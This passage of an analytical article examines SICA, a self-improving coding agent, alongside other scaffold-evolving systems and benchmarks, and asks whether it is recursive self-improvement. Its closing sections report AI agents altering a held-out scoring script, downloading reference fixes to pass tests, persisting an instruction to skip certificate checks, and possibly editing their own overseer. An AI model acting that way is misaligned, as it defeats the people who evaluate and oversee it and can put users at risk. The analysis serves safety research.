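This weakens the case for compounding in SICA. A better file editor lets the agent carry out an idea faster and with fewer mistakes, but it does little to help the agent come up with the next idea. Ideas come mostly from the language model, which stays the same. The scaffold can still help by showing the model better evidence about what went wrong. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), a later system of this kind, focuses on what evidence to give the agent that makes the edits.

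The Darwin Gödel Machine had a similar problem, even though o1 wrote the proposals. Early in its run on SWE-bench Verified, three different failures led to the same proposal, which was to let the agent change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. Of 145 edits in the public logs, only 12 fixed the task that had prompted them. Rong He calculates that about 16 would have done so if the choice of failed task had made no difference. There is no sign that studying a particular failure made an edit more likely to fix it, though the edits may still have been useful, since the prompt asked o1 for general improvements.

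Seeing a failure more directly is not always enough to produce a better edit. In a separate experiment, a small model rewrote its own instructions after seeing a question it had got wrong and the correct answer. Of 27 revisions, 14 fixed that question, about twice as many as expected by chance. But the average score on all 180 questions fell by 19 points, largely because many revisions damaged the rules for presenting an answer. When Rong He first planted faulty rules in the instructions, the revisions raised the score by 5.4 points on average. Self-editing worked better when there was a clear flaw to repair. SICA's overwriting tool was such a flaw, and good ideas may have become harder to find once SICA had replaced it.

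SICA could have worked on this weakness by improving its tool for analysing the archive or changing how it chose its next edit, but none of the fourteen listed edits did either. The ranking did little to reward such edits, because a version that was better at choosing edits but no better at the benchmarks would have the same utility as its parent. It would make the next edit only if it ranked higher by chance.

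## What a scaffold adds when the model stays the same

SICA made its gains with a model from October 2024. Newer models may perform better with a poor scaffold, which would leave an agent less to gain from rewriting its scaffold, but they might also make better use of a good one. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 change the scaffold and keep the model fixed.

### A gain of 42 points from the scaffold alone

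The Mendel Gödel Machine, from August 2026, searches for better agents in much the same way as the Huxley-Gödel Machine, but its editing agent usually compares two records before it changes the code, where the older system's reads the record of one failed attempt. The two records may come from one agent working on two tasks, which can expose a habit that keeps causing failures, or from two agents working on the same task, so that the one that failed can borrow from the one that succeeded.

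The main experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small model whose weights anyone can download. Each search produced 24 agents and made 200 test attempts. The table also shows results for finished scaffolds moved to other benchmarks and models.

| Scaffold evolved on | Tested on | Model | Starting scaffold | Huxley-Gödel | Mendel Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot | Polyglot sample | Qwen3.6 | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
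| Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro sample | Qwen3.6 | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench Multilingual sample | Qwen3.6 | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Verified sample | Qwen3.6 | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Verified sample | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Verified sample | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% |
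| Polyglot | All of Polyglot | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | not reported | not reported | 96.9% |

The Polyglot gain does not appear to come from overfitting to the sample used in the search. With Qwen3.6, the evolved agent solved 210 of the 225 Polyglot exercises (93.3%). If it solved 55 in the sample, as before, it also solved about 93% of the rest, which the search had never used.

The 96.9% score with DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much harder to interpret. The paper doesn't give this model's Polyglot score with the starting scaffold, so we can't tell whether the evolved scaffold added two points or 40.

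On SWE-bench Verified, the evolved scaffold raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by 30 points. But the team ran the DeepSeek models with thinking mode off and Qwen3.6 with it on, which probably explains why the small Qwen model started 23 points ahead. The ranking site LLM Stats, in *SWE-Bench Verified* (2026), lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max, apparently the same model at its highest reasoning setting, at 80.6%. The evolved scaffold may therefore have recovered some of the performance lost by turning thinking off.

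The best Polyglot agent contains three successive edits:

1. A prompt tells the agent to read the existing code and test files before it writes anything.
2. The agent extracts a plan from those files, with the exact class names, method signatures and error messages. It then writes code to match the plan and goes through a checklist.
3. The scaffold runs the tests, returns their output to the model and asks for repairs, up to five times.

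These edits change the agent's working procedure, which almost none of SICA's fourteen listed edits did. They also depend on tests being available. According to the paper, agents had no access to private tests during evolution, but the evolved code reads test files in the task folder and runs them. If those files resemble the tests used for grading, the agent can keep correcting its answer until it passes.

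SWE-bench Verified hides the tests that check the fix, and there the gain with Qwen3.6 was only 10 points, or six tasks out of 60. The scaffold evolved on that benchmark looks for existing tests related to the problem and traces the code they run. It allows up to two further rounds of repair, then removes changes that have little connection to the problem or to files the agent has viewed. (An appendix gives this agent's score as 61.7%, without explaining the conflict with the 78.3% in the tables.)

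The team ran each search once, so the differences between methods are uncertain. For example, a version of the new method without comparisons between agents scored 74.6% on Polyglot, below the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 77.9%, even though that system makes neither kind of comparison.

A low starting score did not guarantee a large gain. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, a larger model specialised in coding, the score on the SWE-bench Verified sample rose only from 33.3% to 41.7%. The paper attributes this to the model's weaker reasoning, which leads it to misjudge why an attempt failed. If so, stronger reasoning would help a model improve its scaffold, even if it also reduces the need for improvement.

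### Writing tools during the task

SICA builds tools before it starts a new task, whereas *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent build them while it works. It starts with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines that gives the model only a shell. It adds instructions for writing tools as small scripts, and a reminder after every step to consider whether a new tool would help.

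Many of the resulting tools edit or search files, as SICA's do. Others suit a single task, such as a script the agent wrote in a library-catalogue project to display records in a specialised format. The agent discards its tools when the task ends, so each attempt starts from the same scaffold.

Xia and colleagues tested several models on 50 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified and four models on the full benchmark. Each cell shows the score with plain mini-SWE-agent, then the score with tool writing.

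| Model | 50 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 44% → 14% | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 60% → 58% | 59.8% → 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 60% → 68% | 65.0% → 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% → 64% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% → 76% | 70.6% → 75.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 74.2% → 77.4% |

The full benchmark doesn't support Xia and colleagues' conclusion that stronger models benefit more from writing their own tools, although the small sample suggests it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain shrinks from 14 points in the small sample to 4.8 in the full benchmark, and Gemini 3 Pro, the highest scorer, gains the same amount as GPT-5 Mini. GPT-5 Nano's collapse is too large to be chance, though. It often misunderstood the purpose of the tools and got stuck in loops. A model apparently needs a certain level of ability to extend its own scaffold, and models above that level gained three to five points.

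The reminder after each step seems to matter. In the 50-task sample, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% without tool writing, 64% with the opening instructions alone and 76% with the reminders as well. It wrote almost as many tools without the reminders (2.9 per task) as with them (3.3). With only 50 tasks, part of the 12-point difference could be luck.

On SWE-bench Pro, the agent scored 45.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while SWE-agent, which has about 7,000 lines of code and hand-made tools, scored 43.6%. The difference of 16 tasks out of 731 is well within sampling error. So the agent's own tools were about as good as the hand-made ones, and they required no preparation before the task.

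Xia and colleagues also report 65.0% on the 60 tasks from the re-run of SICA's rule, where SICA's agent had scored 50.0% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 56.7%. This lead can't all be due to tool writing. GPT-5 Mini in plain mini-SWE-agent already solves 59.8% of the full benchmark, so the simple human-built scaffold may have been better than all the evolved ones before it wrote any tools.

### The same model in several scaffolds

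Self-improving systems usually start from a scaffold with obvious faults. Comparisons of finished scaffolds show how much performance still varies between them once developers have fixed those faults.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds. Each of the six combinations attempted the same 50 command-line tasks once, with 15 minutes per task.

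| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000–37,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1.1–1.5 million |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | about 840,000 |

The success rates differ by at most eight percentage points, or four tasks. Token use differs by a factor of about 40, though the scaffolds count tokens differently, which may explain part of the gap. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, while OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns.

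A single run per combination of model and scaffold can't separate the scaffold's effect from the model's randomness. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, added the missing control by rerunning many combinations unchanged. They tested seven models in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent. All seven attempted the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the human screeners expected to take more than an hour. Four also attempted the other 445 tasks that the team could run and score. The table gives their success rates, with second runs after a comma.

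| Scaffold | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.7% | 78.2% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 95.1% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 71.5%, 70.3% | 79.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 93.1% |
| OpenCode | 66.6% | 70.1% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 93.4% |

No scaffold consistently did best. In the median comparison, changing the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of the 45 hard tasks. Repeating a run changed the same share, and changing the model changed 26%.

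A few combinations produced large effects. OpenCode was eight to nine points behind with Qwen3.8-27B, probably because of how it handles long replies. When a reply reaches the length limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. This ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, and 33 of them failed. But OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

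The Mendel Gödel Machine's starting agent scored 68.3% with Qwen3.6 on 60 tasks. In mini-SWE-agent, the same model solved about 67% of Liu and Han's hard and easier tasks combined, so the starting agent was not unusually weak on this benchmark. The evolved agent's score of 78.3% would be a real advance on the ready-made scaffolds if it held up on tasks beyond the 60 used in the search.

### Simple scaffolds and elaborate ones

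The percentage-point gap between a minimal scaffold and a more elaborate one has narrowed. The first three rows below come from the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), and the last comes from Liu and Han.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Maker's scaffold | Gap | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 | 22% |
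| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 95.1% | 2.0 | 29% |

(The survey labels its Opus row "4 / 4.5", so the two scores in the third row may not come from exactly the same model.)

The last column divides the gap by the number of tasks that the minimal scaffold failed. This share does not decline, as the maker's scaffold had roughly a fifth to a quarter fewer failures each time. The shrinking gap could therefore simply mean that the benchmark is running out of unsolved tasks. However, the comparison is loose because the makers chose their own test conditions, and the lead with Opus 5.5 is not statistically significant.

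Removing tools gives better evidence. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code and ran Claude Opus 5 on the 45 hard tasks. The score stayed within one task of the normal result, and the same happened when they removed the shell instead. Ten of SICA's fourteen listed edits concerned changing files, but a model from 2026 could do without file-editing tools.

Weaker models still need tools beyond a shell. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a full set of tools with a shell alone in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. Using only the shell raised the large model Nemotron-3 550B's success rate on SWE-bench tasks by 3.6% and cut the cost by 53%. The full set raised a weaker Mistral model's success rate by 23.2%. A third of the Mistral model's attempts with only a shell ended without editing any file, compared with about 1% with the full set. SICA was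 in a similar position early on.

Scaffolds also matter more when resources are limited. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) restricted a model to about 20,000 tokens of context and eight minutes per attempt. With a scaffold that kept the whole conversation, the model solved 43 of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks. It solved 72 with a scaffold that shortened old tool outputs and intervened when the agent was stuck. Three other models also improved with this second scaffold. SICA worked under a five-minute limit, which may account for part of its gain.

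Some studies find larger differences between complete scaffolds. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), which tests general-purpose agents on software repairs, reports that success rates vary substantially with the model fixed. According to Liu and Han, the scores of five of its scaffolds span 27.4 points on one model. They also note that one scaffold in that study scored 19.1% when barely connected to the benchmark and 73.4% when properly connected. Repairing a scaffold that prevents the model from working normally can therefore add more than 50 points, but that gain doesn't indicate how much further refinement would add.

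Refining a scaffold often adds little. Liu and Han cite tests in which Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold on a fixed model. The releases brought no significant gain and nearly doubled the model's token use.

A scaffold that an agent develops itself can also perform about as well as products built by people. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes its own code through reviewed commits. Using the same model, it solved 58.2% of 655 SWE-bench Pro tasks and OpenAI's Codex solved 59.4%, a difference well within chance. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, it scored 86.7% after an audit, compared with 83.8% for Claude Code. But the two used different Claude models, so the lead can't be attributed to the scaffold.

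### SWE-bench Verified in late 2026

Models can now solve nearly all the tasks in the benchmark behind SICA's headline score. In September 2026, Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, which leaves 15 tasks unsolved. Without internet access, Claude Opus 5.5 solved about 93% of the 492 tasks that Liu and Han kept.

These scores are suspiciously high given the faults in the benchmark. When OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's audit found about 82 tasks whose tests reject correct solutions. An agent that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. A score of 97.0% requires passing at least 67 of them.

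A test that rejects some correct solutions still accepts others, so a good model may pass if its solution happens to take the form the developers chose. But leading models can reproduce some of the original fixes from training, so memorization probably contributes to scores in this range.

Agents can also look up the answer during the test. Liu and Han found that in early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the developers' fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked network access. Scores from agents with web access are hard to trust unless someone has checked whether the agents looked up the answers.

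Developers have moved to several harder tests rather than a single replacement. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in four languages, but it has a similar leak. Each task's name contains the identifier of its fix, and Razzhigaev and colleagues found that both agents they compared had reached reference solutions through web search or the project's history. They removed the affected tasks before comparing scores.

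Senior SWE-Bench, from the company Snorkel AI, also judges the quality of a solution. Ehrenberg (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* that GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% of the tasks by the basic measure but only 15.9% when taste and design counted too. Claude Fable 5 solved 46.5% by the basic measure and 29.1% by the stricter one. By the end of July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 62.1% on the basic measure, according to Snorkel AI (2026). This test still had room to show a large gain from a better scaffold, unlike SWE-bench Verified.

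### Reading a 53% from 2025

SICA's 53% is a poor guide to what coding agents can do now. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the next model in the series SICA used, scores 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold with a single tool. SICA reached that level after 14 rounds of editing and spending most of its $7,000. By 2026, a small downloadable model scored about 67% in mini-SWE-agent.

The number also depends on the test conditions, including the five-minute limit. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, test environments and token limits in its own version of the benchmark, and the models it retested scored significantly higher.

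SICA's gain of about 30 points also depended on a low starting score. A strong model in a minimal scaffold starts too high to gain as much on the same tasks. If Claude Opus 5.5 started at 93%, fifteen rounds of perfect edits could help it solve only three or four more of the 50 tasks.

Gains of SICA's size are possible with weaker models or on benchmarks where the starting procedure is poor, as with the Mendel Gödel Machine on Polyglot. With strong models in competent scaffolds, the measured differences are mostly a few points. Detecting differences that small takes hundreds of tasks and repeated runs, so a test like SICA's, with 50 tasks and a single run, could not do it reliably.

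## Is this recursive self-improvement

Robeyns and colleagues call SICA "self-improving" and "self-referential", but they use "recursively" for systems like it only in their section on safety. The abstract for ICLR's 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement applies the term more freely. It describes recursive self-improvement as moving from thought experiments to deployed systems, and its first example is agents that rewrite their own codebases or prompts. SICA rewrites its own codebase, but whether that is enough depends on the definition, and the definitions differ mainly over something that Robeyns and colleagues did not measure.

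### Good, Yudkowsky and Schmidhuber

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His argument doesn't require a program to rewrite itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets Good's idea as a feedback process in technological development, in which people, AI agents and automated tests can all take part. On this interpretation, the defining feature is that improvements from one cycle add to the capacity to make more.

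Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described a single program, a "seed AI", that improves itself recursively. It can change its own architecture as well as learn new content, so it can improve how it thinks, including how it finds further improvements.

Running a program on itself doesn't automatically produce recursive self-improvement. A compiler translates source code into a program that a computer can run, and some compilers also make that program faster. If such a compiler processes its own source code, the result is a faster compiler. A second pass achieves nothing more, because the faster compiler uses the same methods to speed up programs and so produces the same output, only sooner.

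Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave self-rewriting an exact mathematical form. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a set of axioms describing its hardware, code and goal, and a second program that searches for proofs. The goal is typically to maximise expected future reward:

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here r is the reward at each step, t is the current time and T is the end of the machine's lifetime. The search program generates candidate rewrites and attempts at proofs. The machine makes a rewrite only after proving that switching to the new code now gives a higher u than keeping the old code. Since the old code would keep searching for rewrites, the proof must also show that waiting for a better one isn't worthwhile. A rewrite can replace any part of the code, including the proof search.

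To keep this guarantee, a Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement that it can't prove useful, and if its time is limited, it also has to ignore those whose proofs take too long to find. Nobody could realistically have proved that a diff-based file editor would help Claude 3.5 Sonnet repair Django, so by this standard SICA would never have made its first edit. SICA makes the change first and runs the benchmarks afterwards, which lets it try almost anything, but a new version may turn out much worse than its parent, as version 13 did.

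### Definitions from 2026

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September 2026 survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues, uses three criteria: gains on tasks, retained abilities, and a better procedure for producing updates. It adds that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement.

The third criterion is an older idea. According to *ReSI* (2026), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguishes self-modification, self-improvement within a fixed algorithm, and recursive self-improvement, in which each new version is better at optimising later versions.

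Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, express a similar distinction in symbols. A learning system A turns experience E into a way of behaving, h:

h = A(B, E)

A system's inductive bias, B, is the set of preferences it uses to choose between behaviours that fit its experience equally well. A function, U, updates B. Recursive self-improvement means that the system improves B autonomously and also revises U. In SICA, B corresponds roughly to the scaffold, and U to the whole editing round, from reading the archive to ranking the result. SICA edits itself with its own tools, so a new file editor changes both B and U.

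### Scoring SICA

Together these definitions suggest eight tests, though none of them requires all eight.

| Test | SICA | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It edits its own code | Yes | It can change its entire codebase |
| The edited version makes the next edit | Yes, when it ranks highest | Six edited versions did so in the reconstructed family tree |
| Task scores rise | Yes, in one run | The repair score rose by about 30 points |
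| Gains last | Partly | Most descendants of version 9 kept its gain, but nobody tried them on new tasks |
| It becomes better at improving itself | Not shown | Nobody compared early and late versions as editors of the same code |
| It changes its model | No | The weights stayed the same throughout |
| It sets its own goals and tests | No | People wrote the ranking formula and chose what to measure |
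| Gains accelerate | No | Most of the gain came by version 9 |

The seventh row is consistent with the paper's statement that the agent entirely curated the file-editing and symbol-location benchmarks "through manual prompting", because a person asked the agent to create them. The published results include both benchmarks from version 0 onwards, so the agent created them before the run began. This shows that SICA can write a benchmark on request, but not that it can notice a gap in its tests or decide what to measure next. *ReSI* draws on recent surveys to separate bounded self-refinement, which works against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also modifies the criteria or machinery of improvement. SICA's ranking formula and benchmarks put it much closer to the bounded kind.

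There is some further support for the third row. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate what a self-improvement loop would look like if none of its edits had any effect. Some versions would still set new records by luck. With N edits and independent errors, the expected number of new records is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

Luck alone would produce an average of 2.4 new utility records over SICA's fifteen edits, with a standard deviation of about 1.3. In the reconstructed family tree, seven edits set a new record. The reconstruction is approximate and some of the records were very narrow, but seven is many more than luck would usually produce. The overall rise in utility was probably real, at least on the tasks that SICA used for selection.

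Chen and colleagues also grade the evidence behind 20 well-known self-improvement works on a scale from E0 to E4. SICA gets E1, the lowest grade in the group, which means that its gain was measured only on development tasks. An AI assistant did the first round of grading, and a human check of a sample found many errors. SICA's grade is easy to confirm, however, because its paper contains no held-out test, no repeat of the main run and no comparison of editors. A test of the first and last versions on unused repair tasks would have been enough for an E2.

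### The case for calling it recursive

SICA meets every part of one broad definition of recursive self-improvement. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a process in which an AI system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the modifications, and uses the revised system for both later tasks and further improvement.

A logged editing session in the appendix to SICA's paper shows the agent using a tool that it had presumably built in an earlier round. While testing and documenting a new feature, the agent changes files four times with `diff_patch_edit`. The paper's list of starting tools doesn't include this tool, and the only one it lists for changing files overwrites them.

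SICA may still count as recursive self-improvement even though its underlying model is fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) counts the scaffold as part of the agent, and under that definition an agent that rewrites its scaffold has changed itself. The change was also substantial, raising the share of repair tasks solved by the same model from 17% to about half.

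Experiments with a related system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, give some evidence that self-editing helps. More of the attempts produced a working successor when its agents edited themselves than when the starting agent made every edit.

### The case against

An agent can use its improved version to make the next edit without that edit being any better. Yampolskiy's definition of recursive self-improvement requires each version to be better at optimising its successors, and nobody has shown this for SICA. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which concerns robots, divides the issue into three questions: whether the system acts better, whether its new procedure produces better learners from the same starting point, and whether the improved improver improves itself. For SICA, the answer to the first question is yes, and the other two are unanswered.

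The list of edits also gives reason to doubt that SICA is recursively self-improving. Pu and colleagues divide an improvement cycle into four stages: diagnosing a weakness, generating possible revisions, evaluating them, and implementing those that pass. SICA's better file editor and symbol finder can help it write a revision, but none of the fourteen listed edits changed how it diagnosed its weaknesses or evaluated its work. SICA still relied largely on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini to choose what to build, and those models did not improve.

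People supplied the benchmarks, the ranking formula, the five-minute limit and the number of rounds. SICA tried changes to its code and kept the versions that scored well. This kind of search can raise scores even if the agent making the changes never gets better at making them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's experiments, a version that kept this agent fixed achieved more than half of the full system's gain.

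Both sides can accept every row of the table. They disagree mostly about the third criterion of Wu, Xu and colleagues, a better update procedure. SICA is recursive if using the revised agent for the next edit is enough. If the revised agent must also be a better editor, it is unproven whether SICA qualifies.

Some people would apply a stricter test that requires changes to the model or accelerating gains. SICA clearly meets neither requirement, but the survey's three criteria don't include them. Wu, Xu and colleagues conclude that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones. No system in their survey has demonstrated reliably accelerating self-improvement.

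### How to test for a better editor

More runs of SICA would not settle the third criterion, because the editor and the code it edits come from the same version in each round and so change together. Suppose that any competent editor would add 20 points to version 0, which can only overwrite whole files, but only two points to version 15, which has a good file editor. Version 0 would then appear to be ten times as good an editor as version 15, even if the two were equally good. Conversely, an editor that never improves could produce growing gains if its early changes made the code easier to improve.

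Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this. If each improver works only on its own version of the system, then without further assumptions, no number of runs can separate the improver's contribution from the starting code's. Their solution is a *swap test*, in which an earlier and a later improver work on identical copies of one system with the same budget. The twenty-edit experiment with versions 0 and 15 would be such a test.

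*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) sets a similar requirement for its third level, with shared starting points, matched resources and independent tests. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) adds a second way to pass. A system shows "positive recursive gain" if it can achieve a greater improvement than its producer with the same resources, or a comparable improvement with less work. The second way matters for SICA because better file tools seem more likely to make an editing session cheaper than to produce a better idea. The logged session took about ten minutes and cost about $6. If version 0 needed twice the time and money for an equally good edit to the same code, SICA would pass for that round. Robeyns and colleagues did not publish session costs by version.

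Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claim a better improvement procedure, and 23 of those report some related comparison. Only four run a swap test, which compares an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with the same budget.

The results of such tests vary. In the MetaRSI system, the original improver added 4.9 points to one copy of a system, while the updated improver added 7.2 to another. The Self-Taught Optimizer's improved version helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, a weaker open model. Its creators published this test well before SICA appeared, and SICA's paper cites their work. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared an agent discovered by their system with one engineered by people, using each as the improver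 three times from the same start. The two groups of runs finished at 0.780 and 0.782, and the team called the result inconclusive.

SICA's results concern one program built around fixed models. Showing that AI speeds up a whole company's research would require a different kind of evidence, because people take part in that research and the models themselves change.

### The authors' view of the risks

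Robeyns and colleagues consider SICA's risks small, partly because there seem to be limits to what a system can achieve by changing only its scaffold. Their evidence is the second run, in which the added reasoning components barely helped. But that run started from a high score and used a model already trained to reason, so it is weak evidence of where the limit is. The Mendel Gödel Machine later gained 42 points on a coding benchmark without changing its model.

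A self-editing agent can also become harmful even if its ability is limited. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) on hyperagents, which also rewrite their own code. The experimenters added tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which ordinary checks reject. The editing agent responded by adding a lasting instruction to skip certificate verification, the check that a website is genuine. Later versions inherited this instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless new tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. SICA's versions inherit code and prompts in the same way, and its authors did not test for anything similar.

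The first safeguard Robeyns and colleagues propose is observation. SICA has a web page that shows the agent's reasoning, actions and calls to sub-agents, and its overseer checks each run every 30 seconds by default. The overseer can use a different model from the agent it watches. The researchers consider observation a strong safeguard because, they argue, fixed weights make it difficult, though not impossible, for a model to hide messages in its written reasoning.

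People could not have watched all of SICA's activity closely. If each version attempted about 200 problems, the published times add up to roughly 110 hours. The fifteen code changes would be much easier to review. SICA could also edit the overseer, although none of the listed edits did. The paper doesn't report how often the overseer caught a real problem, or whether a person reading the logs would notice a harmful edit.

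The second safeguard is to add safety tests to the benchmarks, so that a new version must pass them before it becomes the next editor. Robeyns and colleagues describe this option but did not use it in their runs. In their list of contributions, they write that scores rose "even with consideration given to safety constraints", but their ranking formula included only benchmark performance, cost and time.

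The tests' effect would depend on how they entered the ranking. If a safety benchmark were one of five equally weighted parts of the average, a ten-point fall in safety would lower utility by just 0.01, which a version could offset by saving 12 seconds per problem. A separate pass mark would prevent this trade. *ReSI* checks each update with a fixed "Pareto gate", a term that usually means a change can't improve one measure at the expense of another.

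The tests also need protection from the agent. Chen and colleagues report that an evolved agent in the study by Srikanth and colleagues altered a held-out scoring script. SICA's two synthetic benchmarks were part of its own codebase, so it may have been able to alter them too. None of the listed edits did so, but a safety test stored in that codebase would be a weak safeguard.

Robeyns and colleagues expect greater risks if a system updates its model's weights as well as its scaffold. They write that observation alone would then be "clearly inadequate", and they call for more research on safety mechanisms. They did not test such a system, but their suggestions for future work include fine-tuning the model at each iteration to work with the tools the agent has just built.
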